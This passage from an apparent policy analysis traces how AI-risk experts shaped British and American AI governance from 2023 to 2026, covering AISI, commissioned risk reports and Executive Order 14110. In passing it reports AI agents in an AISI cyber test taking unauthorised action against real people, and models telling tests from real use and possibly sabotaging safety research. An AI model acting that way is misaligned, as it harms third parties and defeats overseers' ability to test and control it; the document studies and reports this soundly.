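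The experts had much less success with proposals that would have required the government to give something up. In July 2023 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute with roots in Oxford, contributed to a paper on regulating frontier models. Staff of OpenAI, DeepMind and Microsoft were among the co-authors, and one idea in it was to license the most powerful models. The think tank presented the paper to Sunak's AI advisers in Downing Street. The government made frontier AI the theme of its summit but did not introduce licences. In May 2024 Hogarth was still setting out the government's view that premature or excessively broad regulation could damage innovation.

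This pattern fits the view that leaders follow expert advice when it serves them politically better than the view that they defer to knowledge. Sunak followed advice that made Britain look important, but not advice that might have driven companies away. Inviting China to his summit was a partial exception because it annoyed people in his own party, though it also made the summit a much bigger event.

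Haydn Belfield, who worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and identified as an effective altruist, gave groups like his little credit for the change in 2023. They had petitioned the government for years, and he wasn't sure they had got any better at it, but he thought the world had got worse. By his account, they got a hearing mainly because of the shock, as the theory predicts.

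### The dispute over effective altruism

Critics at the time attributed more influence to the network than Belfield did, and objected to it. *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*, a Byline Times investigation from October 2023, traced the funding of the taskforce's members. It reported that Krueger had received about $2.3 million from effective altruist bodies. Christiano was working at OpenAI and was a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy when the foundation made its grant to the company. Most of the partners the taskforce announced in September also had funding from effective altruist donors.

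These ties show that the government recruited from one network, but not that the donors directed its decisions. In 2023, few people who had never had a grant from Open Philanthropy could test a frontier model for dangerous abilities. A British government spokesperson disputed that effective altruism had influenced AI policy. That denial is hard to accept in full, given who was designing the tests, but an official can use a researcher's test without sharing the philosophy of the researcher's donor.

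Financial ties to companies are a more serious problem. Hogarth had invested in Anthropic, one of the companies whose models the taskforce was to test. Byline Times also points out that Hassabis had invested in the firm Clifford co-founded, and that Google had given about $10 million to Mila, Bengio's institute in Montreal. When the government appointed Hogarth, it said he would sell his personal holdings in companies building foundation models. The taskforce promised its members would follow the department's normal rules on conflicts of interest, but the department did not answer when Byline Times asked what this meant in practice.

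People within the field also had doubts. Luke Kemp, who worked at the same Cambridge centre as Belfield, had reservations about existential risk organisations seconding staff to government. He thought researchers with deep connections to the bodies they want to regulate could not expect the public to trust them. Andrea Miotti of Conjecture, an AI safety company, thought effective altruists had become subservient to the AI companies, and called this regulatory capture. Open Philanthropy replied that many of its grantees were supporting strong regulation over the industry's objections. Each description fitted some of the network, since some members wanted licences or a pause and others worked for the companies that would have needed the licences.

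Marsh, who led technology research at the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argued instead that governments should pay attention to people whom automated decisions on welfare or credit were hurting now. This would counterbalance the attention that catastrophic risk already received from rich organisations and eager journalists. He accepted that governments should also consider speculative risks to national security, and thought that the agreement to test models before release could be useful. He wanted the new institutes to examine labour conditions, data collection and environmental effects too.

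Donelan replied that other governments were already handling those problems. This was true of the European Union but did not help people in Britain, where the white paper had left present harms to existing regulators without giving them new powers. But ministers had chosen that approach in March, before the taskforce existed and the catastrophic-risk experts arrived, so a summit on another subject probably would not have produced a law on automated welfare decisions.

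### The bill that did not arrive

Sunak lost the general election of July 2024 to Keir Starmer's Labour Party, and AISI lost its chief political supporter. Yet the experts' prospects seemed to have improved, because Labour had promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", which went further than anything Sunak had offered. In November AISI announced that the government planned to put it on a statutory footing, and said this would help give it the power and independence it needed.

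Two years later Parliament had not passed such a law, and the government had not introduced the promised bill. A likely reason, which TIME had pointed to in January 2025, was that Britain's economy was struggling and ministers were counting on growth from an industry that the heads of AI companies could expand or withdraw. Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that ministers were still struggling that October to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

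Because no law required the companies to cooperate, AISI depended on their goodwill. "We want to preserve our relationships with labs," Irving told TIME, adding that this was hard to avoid in a purely voluntary system. Experts inside government therefore had a reason to be tactful with the companies that academics and campaigners did not have.

### The renaming of February 2025

On 14 February 2025, days after Britain declined to sign the Paris summit declaration, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed AISI the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, AISI would concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and would form a new team on criminal misuse with the Home Office. It would no longer focus on bias or freedom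 of speech. In the same release, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic to use AI in public services and help the economy grow.

Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and Hogarth, who remained chair, said it had been about security from the start. Rachovitsa disagrees, calling the renaming part of a sharp turn. She notes that AISI removed references to unequal outcomes, harm to individual welfare and public accountability from its public materials, and replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience". In her view, it now works only on security risks, which she defines as threats from malicious actors, and has little scope to study how AI influences people.

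The AI Security Institute's own list of posts supports her on bias and contradicts much of the rest. Under the new name its researchers published the following:

| Date | Work |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | an approach to technical solutions for misuse and loss of control |
| April 2025 | a paper on controlling AI agents that may not share their users' aims |
| September 2025 | a study of whether chatbots inform or misinform voters |
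| December 2025 | a study of how AI models persuade people |
| February 2026 | grants for 60 projects on alignment |
| April 2026 | tests of whether models would sabotage AI safety research |

The institute's funding of 60 alignment projects suggests that it had not given up on loss of control, though a list of publications doesn't show how much effort went into each subject. The catastrophic-risk experts kept most of their programme, while those who wanted AISI to study discrimination lost out. The new name suggests almost the reverse, because many people had associated "safety" with the catastrophic-risk experts.

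### AISI in 2026

By 2026 AISI had tests that other governments wanted. In April it evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos model and showed that the model could exploit security weaknesses. ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that Liz Kendall, by then technology secretary, said afterwards that many countries were extremely interested in learning from AISI's work. The tests also became riskier to run. Later that year AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its routine cyber tests had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

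In September, AISI's access to models seemed at risk. *Politico* reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the American government had tested them. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes a letter in which AISI said that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* states that the Trump administration had blocked testers abroad. British ministers never confirmed a general loss of access.

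On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, announced that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He was careful about how long this would last, saying that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

Ministers then began seeking legal powers, though not through the bill Labour had promised. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that the government added a clause to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. The government also gave AISI another £120 million in the October budget.

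A month later, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the cross-party MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, still found that AISI was not a regulator and that voluntary cooperation did not guarantee it access to new models. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the MPs wanted a separate regulator that could halt dangerous training or prohibit a model's release, with AISI supplying the technical evidence.

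Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, showed little interest in AI at first. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the *Financial Times*'s judgement that it was "largely peripheral" for him when he took office. On 30 November he told a committee of MPs that AI was approaching the point where it could improve itself without human direction. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* attributes this view to his conversations with AISI and the heads of AI companies. AISI had written to him about the growing risks, and he asked it to publish the letter. He set up a cabinet committee on AI, with himself as chair, and promised to seek an international agreement on AI safety during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. AISI was to publish details of new international standards before the group's next meeting.

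Besides the letter, Burnham had a cyberattack on his mind. It had just forced the work and pensions ministry to take services offline, and he thought the attackers had used AI. He had also spoken to Amodei and Hassabis that weekend, as Sunak had in May 2023. Nobody can say what he would have done without the letter. But an attack on a benefits office is a reason to improve cyber defences, which he also promised to do, and doesn't obviously lead to a speech about machines that improve themselves. Somebody had to make that connection for him, and this time the prime minister could get an assessment from scientists employed by the government as well as from the companies.

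Experts' access in Britain therefore mostly changed form rather than disappearing. In 2023 it depended on one interested prime minister, and it weakened when he left. The institute he had founded kept the experts in government during the two years when their subject was out of favour, and gave them a way back to Downing Street when a new prime minister became worried. Yet AISI still had to ask companies for their models, and a foreign government could apparently tell those companies to refuse. At the start of December 2026, Burnham was asking companies to be transparent and offering them AISI's help with testing, but Parliament had not yet passed the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill.

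## Risk assessments that governments commissioned, and what became of their advice

Experts' conversations with ministers rarely leave a public trace, but their reports do, and anyone can compare a report's advice with what the government did next. A commissioned assessment is a study of a risk that a government orders, either from its own staff or from outsiders. Governments use these studies in three ways:

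- **To decide.** The government hasn't made up its mind, and a different finding would lead it to act differently.
- **To justify a decision.** The government has already chosen a policy and wants experts' authority behind it.
- **To postpone a decision.** The government doesn't want to act yet, and a call for more research gives it a reason to wait.

Dates help to distinguish governments that used a report to make a decision from those that used it to justify one, because a report that comes out after a decision cannot have caused it. It is harder to tell when a government is using a report to postpone a decision, since waiting for evidence is sometimes sensible. One useful sign is whether the government has said what evidence would make it act.

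### Britain's papers of October 2023

The British government published three papers on the risks of AI a week before the Bletchley summit. Civil servants wrote the main one, *Frontier AI*, which described what current models could do and what might go wrong. Eight outsiders commented on it, including Bengio, Christiano and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who doubts many of the more dramatic claims about AI. According to a notice at the front, the paper represented neither government policy nor the reviewers' views.

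The second paper, the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), set out five scenarios for 2030. The Government Office for Science wrote them, consulting more than 50 experts between April and September. In one, AI falls short of investors' expectations. In another, a company launches a system so capable that evaluators can't tell whether it is hiding something from them. The third paper, *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, drew on intelligence assessments and covered only the next two years.

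The civil servants thought loss of control was possible only if an AI system had both a disposition to reduce human control and the ability to succeed against people trying to stop it. The disposition could come from someone's instructions or from training that had given the system unintended goals. They thought existing systems lacked the ability, and called catastrophic loss of control "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk". The Government Office for Science found too little evidence to rule out an existential threat, but added that many experts thought one highly unlikely. The experts' dates for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks, ranged from 2025 to 2070, and some expected it never to arrive. The office also warned that many of those who expected it soon had a commercial interest in it.

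Only the intelligence paper gave numerical ranges for its probability terms. "Unlikely" meant 25–35%, and "highly unlikely" meant 10–20%. Its analysts thought that generative AI was unlikely to fully automate hacking by 2025, and that open-source models were highly unlikely to overtake the best commercial ones by then. They were almost certain (95% or more) that unanticipated threats would emerge. None of the papers estimated the probability of losing control of AI.

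Sunak responded on 26 October, the day after the papers appeared online. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023), he called them "a stark warning" and announced the AI Safety Institute. He also promised "not to rush to regulate", and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something "we don't yet fully understand".

The papers justified the summit and the testing programme but can't have caused them, because Sunak had announced the summit in June and his taskforce already had its £100 million. He used the experts' uncertainty to postpone a decision on legislation, and did not say what finding would change his mind. The civil servants had pointed towards this conclusion from the first page of the main paper, where they wrote that the government believed more research was needed and that "this report explains why".

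The Government Office for Science also reported, however, that most of the experts it spoke to thought policy intervention would be necessary to deal with the risks comprehensively. Sunak didn't mention this. In his defence, the office had not said which intervention the experts wanted, and setting up a government institute to test models is a form of intervention.

Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute rejected the argument from ignorance on the day of the speech. In Oxford Sparks' *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023), he called it overly bleak and said it ignored years of research on how AI works and how to reduce its social and ethical risks. He was right about risks such as biased hiring software, which researchers had studied for years, but his case was weaker for the most capable models. According to the main paper, attempts to explain the inner workings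 of AI had succeeded only for a small fraction of behaviours in toy models. Ignorance about the risks of the most capable models was therefore a poor reason to delay rules on the risks that researchers had already studied.

### Two American reports that disagreed

In late 2022, before ChatGPT's public release, the US State Department commissioned advice on catastrophic AI risk from Gladstone AI, a four-person firm founded the year before. VentureBeat dates the start of the work to October, while GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction* dates the commission to November. Steve Bunnell, a former senior adviser at the Department of Homeland Security, said in a Gladstone press release that the firm had also prepared that department's leaders for generative AI well before ChatGPT. Company publicity is weak evidence, but the timing of the State Department contract is not in serious doubt. Some catastrophic-risk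 experts therefore had access to the American government before ChatGPT's release, which supposedly gave them that access.

The firm interviewed more than 200 people, including researchers and executives at the leading AI companies and national security officials from several countries. It proposed overlapping controls, so that no single failure would be disastrous. *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024) recommended that the government begin with temporary safeguards and export controls, build up its own expertise, create a new regulatory agency, and finally extend the system to other countries. The firm compared its options by how long an actor starting from scratch would need to train a system equal to the best in the world (Claims Journal, 2024). A control that lengthens this time gives governments longer to notice and respond.

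Some of the report's proposals were drastic. It proposed that Congress make it illegal to train a model above a certain compute threshold without a licence, and suggested that the new agency might set the threshold just above the level of GPT-4. It also urged the government to urgently consider banning companies from publishing the weights of powerful models. The report included private guesses by technical staff at AI companies, who put the chance of an AI incident with "global and irreversible effects" during 2024 at between 4% and 20%. No such incident occurred that year, and the firm had cautioned that the estimates were informal and probably biased.

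The only documented official position is a disclaimer on the title page that the authors' views are not those of the State Department or the US government. By the end of 2025 Congress had not created the agency, and training a large model still required no licence. The report's practical weakness was that the State Department cannot license American companies, and most of the advice was for Congress and agencies that hadn't asked for it. Gladstone AI evidently saw the problem, because it later wrote a policy guide for Congress.

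Four months after the Gladstone report became public, another part of the US government gave the opposite advice on model weights. Biden's Executive Order 14110 had told the Commerce Department to consult the public on models whose weights anyone can download. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on communications policy, asked for comments in February 2024. In July it sent the president its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024).

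NTIA based its analysis on marginal risk, the risk that open weights add to what already exists. An open model that can explain how to grow a dangerous bacterium adds little risk if a search engine or a closed chatbot gives the same explanation. It adds more if the closed chatbot refuses to answer and users can strip the refusals out of the open model. NTIA couldn't work out the total. It wrote, "Quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult" (quoted in Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House*, 2024), and admitted to having little insight into future models. It concluded that the government should not restrict open weights (Akin's *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, 2024), and wanted officials to monitor the risks instead.

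Gladstone AI and NTIA both accepted that nobody could predict what the next models would do, but Gladstone AI wanted controls until someone had shown that powerful models were safe, while NTIA wanted evidence of danger before the government imposed controls. The best argument for Gladstone AI's view is that a company can never recall model weights once it has published them. The best argument for NTIA's is that restrictions would do certain and immediate harm to small companies, universities and non-profits, which rely on open models that they could not afford to build. More research would help with either argument, but it can't determine whether it is worse to restrict safe models or to release dangerous ones.

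### What became of the advice on open weights

The Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* lists much of what NTIA proposed, so the advice can be checked point by point. The results below show how closely policy matched the advice by the end of 2025, whether or not the advice was the reason.

| NTIA's advice, July 2024 | What the government did | Result |
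|---|---|---|
| Do not restrict open weights for now | Neither Biden nor Trump restricted them, and Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open models | Adopted |
| Build up evidence about the risks | Government testing continued, but developers' duty to report large training runs lapsed when Trump revoked Biden's order | Adopted in part |
| Measure how long open models take to match the leading closed ones | In September 2025 CAISI compared open models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American models | Adopted in part |
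| Keep expert staff in government | The US AI Safety Institute lost its director in February 2025 but survived as CAISI | Adopted in part |
| Develop benchmarks and definitions for deciding when to act | Neither administration published a level of risk at which it would restrict weights | Ignored |
| Keep open the possibility of restricting access later | Trump's plan left the choice between open and closed release to developers | Reversed |

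Of these cases, NTIA's report on open models comes closest to an assessment that a government used to make a decision. Biden's order had left open whether to restrict them, and NTIA could have recommended doing so. But the government could follow NTIA's main recommendation by doing nothing, which also pleased the companies and researchers who wanted open models. The harder recommendation was to work out in advance what evidence would justify a restriction. Without that, the government could keep monitoring indefinitely, whatever it found.

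Trump's plan did include proposals to improve monitoring by sharing information about AI threats and incidents. Joe O'Brien of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, welcomed them in comments the institute published, and said he looked forward to seeing them implemented.

### Why the international report recommends nothing

Sunak's inspiration for the scientific review that came out of the Bletchley summit was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments. Bengio would chair the review, advised by a panel of experts nominated by the participating countries. The mandate, set out in the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), limited the review to summarising existing research and identifying priorities for further research, and barred "policy or regulatory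 recommendations".

The government did not explain this rule when it announced it, but the list of countries that attended suggests a reason. The United States, China, India, France and Saudi Arabia probably would not have agreed on how to regulate AI companies, but each could support a summary of the evidence without committing itself to anything. The IPCC has a similar rule, that its reports should be relevant to policy without prescribing it. However, its member governments approve the summaries line by line, whereas Bengio's panel could only advise him. The governments may have accepted this because he could not recommend policies.

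The procedures also required the writers to explain where and why experts disagreed, and allowed panel members who still objected to have their dissent noted in the text, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024). The interim report appeared on 17 May 2024. The Logic, a Canadian news outlet, described it as "the world's highest-stakes literature review" and noted that the writers had used influential unreviewed work as well as peer-reviewed papers. They had little choice, since much research on frontier models never goes through a journal.

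By the time the full report came out in January 2025, the project involved 100 experts. They addressed what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it brings and how to reduce them. The risks ranged from biological attacks to copyright infringement and loss of privacy. They gave no probability of their own for loss of control, but reported that some experts considered it implausible, some likely, and others improbable but serious enough to deserve attention.

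The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) claims that neither governments nor industry influenced its content. That may well be true of the findings, but the British government chose the chair and the subject, and its AISI hosted the secretariat. A government that cared most about surveillance or jobs would have commissioned a different review.

The rule against recommendations let people with opposed views on policy work on the same text. Princeton University's *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety* names Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor among the contributors. In April 2025 the two argued in an essay that AI is a "normal technology" like electricity, and that policies to keep powerful models in a few hands would make society more fragile. Bengio had taken almost the opposite position the year before, as lead author of a paper in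 *Science* published three days after his interim report. In it, 25 scientists said that governments should be ready to license the most capable future systems and even halt their development.

The University of Oxford (2024) quotes one of the 25, Philip Torr, saying that it was time to go "from vague proposals to concrete commitments". Governments had the evidence in an official report, but the advice appeared in a journal, and they were free to ignore it. The official report made no recommendations, so no minister had to explain rejecting one. This also makes the report's influence very hard to establish, because an official can cite it in support of either a new law or waiting without misusing it.

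Outside experts still thought the report was worthwhile. Carnegie Endowment (2024), which drew on a workshop held that July, judged that it had accomplished a great deal in a short time, and that a shared understanding of the science was an important first step towards collective action. The experience with ozone partly supports that view, although the scientists there also helped governments write the rules.

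The full report said that governments faced an "evidence dilemma". If they act on early evidence, they may impose measures that turn out to be unnecessary or useless. If they wait for conclusive evidence, a sudden improvement in AI may leave them without time to respond. The report partly answered Sunak's argument about laws for something nobody fully understood, by showing that waiting also has risks, but it couldn't settle which choice governments should make.

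### The 2026 edition and a second panel

AI changed too quickly for a yearly report to stay current, so Bengio's team began publishing shorter updates between editions. The second update, published in November (*International AI Safety Report*, 2025), lists secretariat staff at both AISI and Mila. Britain had promised to run the secretariat only until the participating countries agreed on a permanent host.

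The second full edition of the International AI Safety Report came out on 3 February 2026, shortly before a summit in India. It involved more than 100 experts and a panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). Its writers had better evidence than the British civil servants who, in 2023, had described AI agents that got stuck in loops and failed at crucial steps. They reported that models increasingly distinguished tests from real use, which makes safety tests less reliable. Several companies had also added safeguards to new models because their own tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The report concluded that the evidence for several risks had grown substantially and that methods for managing them were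 improving but still insufficient.

They again recommended no specific policies, and governments again had little to respond to. The Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025), a web page that officials updated in June 2026, names the country's panel member, summarises the findings and repeats that the report makes no specific policy recommendations. Britain, China and the European Union backed the new edition. Bengio confirmed that the United States, which had backed the first edition, declined to back this one.

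By then the United Nations had set up its own scientific panel. According to Brookings (2026), that panel's first report informed a meeting of all 193 member states in Geneva in the summer of 2026. Governments could now choose between two international assessments, one with a British secretariat and one under the UN. If Britain had barred recommendations in order to keep every major power on board, the rule worked with China but eventually failed with the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based.

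## Experts inside the US executive branch, from Executive Order 14110 to CAISI

On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required federal agencies to act on several proposals that catastrophic-risk experts had been making. A president can use an executive order to direct how agencies use powers that Congress has already granted, but not to create new ones.

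Experts are embedded in an agency when they hold posts there or when its staff routinely use their methods. Advising is a looser connection, because officials may not act on the advice. Once an agency makes a test or threshold part of its procedures, its staff apply it even after the expert who proposed it leaves or stops advising. An agency can also hire a test's inventor and never run the test.

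### What the order required

*Executive Order 14110* (2023) fills 36 pages in the Federal Register and covers jobs, discrimination, privacy and visas as well as dangerous models. The catastrophic-risk experts' concerns are concentrated in section 4, which applies to what the order calls dual-use foundation models. These are large models, trained on broad data, that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The order's three examples are helping non-experts make biological or nuclear weapons, powerful hacking, and evading human control through deception. Safety researchers had long written about the last of these risks, loss of control.

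Companies that were training such a model, or planning to, had to keep the government informed about three matters:

- their training plans, and how they protected the training from attack;
- who held the model's weights, and how they guarded them;
- how the model did in red-team tests.

Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, wrote guidance on testing, companies had to hand over the results of any tests they had run relating to biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, self-replication or the use of software to influence real or virtual events.

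The order set temporary compute thresholds, which the Commerce Department could change. The reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters also had to report any that could perform 10^20 operations a second. At full theoretical speed, such a cluster would reach the main threshold in 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days. Real training runs are slower, but the government would still have known about every cluster on American soil that could train a covered model in a few weeks.

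The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, noted that Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law. Presidents had mainly used the law to prioritize military orders and, during the pandemic, to obtain medical supplies. Biden used it to collect information, and no official gained the power to stop a training run or a release.

The order's biosecurity provisions relied instead on conditions attached to federal research funding. Laboratories can order synthetic DNA from companies, which can check whether a sequence comes from a dangerous pathogen and whether the customer is legitimate. The order gave the White House science office 180 days to write a framework for these checks. Agencies that fund life-science research would then require their grant holders to buy only from companies that followed the framework. The order also commissioned studies of how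 much AI could help someone make biological weapons.

### How much came from RAND

RAND is a non-profit research organisation that has advised the American government on defence since the 1940s. Its head, Jason Matheny, had been a technology adviser in Biden's White House, and in March 2023 he warned the Senate about AI-designed biological weapons (Matheny, 2023). That September his colleague Jeff Alstott, who had also worked in the White House, gave a Senate subcommittee six proposals for what the government should do, in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023).

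Biden signed his order six weeks later. In a September 2024 letter from the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Ted Cruz, the committee's senior Republican, claimed that the order "captures all six" proposals. A comparison of the proposals with section 4 doesn't support his claim.

| Alstott's proposal | Section 4 of the order | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Owners of clusters with more than 10,000 advanced chips report them, secure them and check who is using them for very large computations | Owners report clusters above 10^20 operations a second; Commerce proposes checks on foreign customers only | Partial |
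| Developers of models above 10^26 operations protect them from theft | Developers above the same threshold report what protection they have | Partial |
| Independent assessors review models, and unsafe ones can be held back | Developers report the results of red-team tests | Mostly missing |
| Companies and government can share safety problems under a legal safe harbour | No such provision | Missing |
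| Gene synthesis companies and equipment makers verify their customers | The framework encourages gene synthesis companies to screen customers | Partial |
| Genetic material above a set length must be screened | The framework encourages screening, and federally funded buyers must use companies that follow it | Partial |

Even where the topics match, the order is usually milder. Nvidia's H100, the leading chip of 2023, performs roughly 10^15 operations a second in the number format then usual for training, so the order's cluster threshold corresponds to about 100,000 chips, ten times Alstott's figure. Cruz also called section 4 a plan to control speech, and wrote that it let officials monitor any company even considering an AI model. The reporting duty covered only models and computing clusters above the thresholds. One test it named, on using software "to influence real or virtual events",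 is vague enough to include propaganda, which gives Cruz's claim about speech some support. But companies only had to report the results, and officials gained no power over what a model could write.

Accounts of the drafting are better evidence of RAND's role than the resemblance is. Politico reported in December 2023 that Alstott and other RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for section 4. According to Cruz's letter, Matheny himself said days before the signing that RAND had helped with the drafting. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) quotes a RAND spokesman's response that RAND exists to do research and share it. In Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee* (September 2025), RAND said that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order but that its researchers had supplied technical expertise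 when policymakers asked. These accounts are compatible if Matheny's staff did the work.

An unnamed AI researcher told Politico there was an important difference between helping officials write down their own priorities and being the first to recommend key provisions. According to Liberty Nation, the researcher called the second an "influence operation". The label is unfair, since think tanks exist to recommend policy, but the distinction is the right one for judging influence. If the White House had already decided on a reporting duty and asked RAND for wording, RAND had little influence even though its wording was adopted.

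The public record doesn't show which happened. Alstott named the 10^26 threshold before the order was published, but the White House was probably circulating drafts by then, so officials may have already chosen it. Officials also had their own reasons to act. They had obtained voluntary promises on testing from seven AI companies in July 2023, and the government had published guidance on DNA screening as early as 2010. RAND's most likely contribution was to turn a general wish to do something about dangerous models into specific duties with numerical thresholds. That matches the prediction that experts shape definitions and tests more than final decisions.

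Experts' influence is harder to judge in the case of licensing. In April 2023, Alstott circulated a detailed proposal to license advanced AI, according to Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023). He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff. He asked recipients to keep it off the public internet because, RAND explained, it wasn't final. The order contains no licensing requirement. The White House may have rejected the idea, but a president would probably have needed Congress to create a licensing system anyway.

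Critics also pointed to RAND's funding. Open Philanthropy gave it more than $15 million in April and May 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity. RAND said that its rules prevent funders from influencing its findings. Matheny and Alstott had worried about these risks long before the grants, so the money more plausibly paid for staff and time than changed their opinions. But a think tank with that much funding can answer a White House request within days, and critics focused on AI's present harms had no comparable sum.

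Alstott's evidence is easier to fault than his funding. He told senators that existing models could help non-state groups carry out biological attacks that would cause pandemics. In Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, objected to a similar study by researchers with Open Philanthropy funding, saying that anyone could find the same information with Google. RAND's own experiment, published in January 2024, supported her point for the models of the time. Plans from teams that used a language model and the internet were not significantly more workable than plans from teams that used the internet alone. The order's biosecurity provisions were still reasonable, because they consisted largely of studies and of checks on DNA purchases that would be useful even without AI.

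### Fellows on outside salaries

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities and non-profits, which may keep paying them. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy helped to start in 2022, used such arrangements to place technology fellows in Washington. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows. A Politico investigation found current and former Horizon fellows at the Defense, Homeland Security and State Departments, and in Congress.

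These fellows worked in government offices, but their salaries came from outside government, and their future careers were often outside it too. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who had co-written a White House paper on AI and civil rights, said the network could push Congress towards policies without members knowing about the conflicts of interest behind them. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, replied that the programme didn't pursue particular policy goals or screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risk. Open Philanthropy said it took no active part in choosing or placing fellows.

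Documents support part of each side's case. An Open Philanthropy page from August 2022 said the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks", but that candidates need not hold any particular worldview. Politico showed who paid the fellows and where they worked, but produced no document showing that a fellow in the executive branch wrote any part of the order. Its evidence about drafting legislation came from Congress.

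Critics could have a point even without such a document. One anonymous researcher told Politico that the network worked by sheer repetition, and that policymakers had come to take extinction risk for granted without anyone first asking whether it was real. Robin Hanson, an economist and former effective altruist, said that many technologists disagreed but had no funding or organisations to make their case. Alexander Berger, the head of Open Philanthropy, answered that people had dismissed his foundation's work on pandemics as speculative until Covid, and that data are always scarce on catastrophes that haven't happened yet. That is a good reason to study the subject, but it doesn't answer Hanson's complaint that officials heard mainly from one side.

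Ben Buchanan's case is better documented. While Matheny was in the White House, between March 2021 and June 2022, he brought in Buchanan from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which Matheny had founded and Open Philanthropy funded almost entirely. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes records released under freedom of information law. They show that Georgetown kept paying Buchanan and the government reimbursed it every month, so taxpayers, not Open Philanthropy, paid for his work. Buchanan said that he had followed all legal and ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff, and that Trump had also hired AI experts under the law that allowed this arrangement.

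Buchanan helped design the restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, which the government imposed in October 2022, before ChatGPT came out. Like Gladstone AI, he and Matheny therefore had access to the government before ChatGPT's release, and they probably had influence too. Matheny had planned to gain such a position. Fox News quotes a 2017 talk in which he told effective altruists that government posts offered "a lot of low-hanging fruit".

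Effective altruists also didn't invent the method of indirectly paying government staff. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) describes how Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic venture of Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, had indirectly paid staff in the White House science office. Cruz later suspected that agencies had relied on borrowed staff to carry out the order. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries* notes that agencies reported completing every required action after hiring only 150 people for AI jobs. It was fair to ask four agencies about this, but the committee didn't show that fellows had made up for the small number of hires.

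### The US AI Safety Institute

The Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute during the Bletchley summit and placed it inside NIST. Biden's order doesn't mention the institute, but the institute took on much of the testing work that the order had given to NIST. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, was an economic policy official rather than a catastrophic-risk expert. She came from the White House, where she had worked on the order's sections on competition, privacy and workers.

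Paul Christiano, who became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in April 2024, was certainly one of the experts inside the executive branch. A month earlier, VentureBeat had reported, citing anonymous sources, that some NIST staff were threatening to resign over the plan to appoint him. According to The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington*, staff had discovered that the Commerce Department was fast-tracking a man who saw a 50% chance of catastrophe once AI reached human level. The Daily Beast is hostile to the AI safety movement and had to correct its account of RAND's role in Executive Order 14110.

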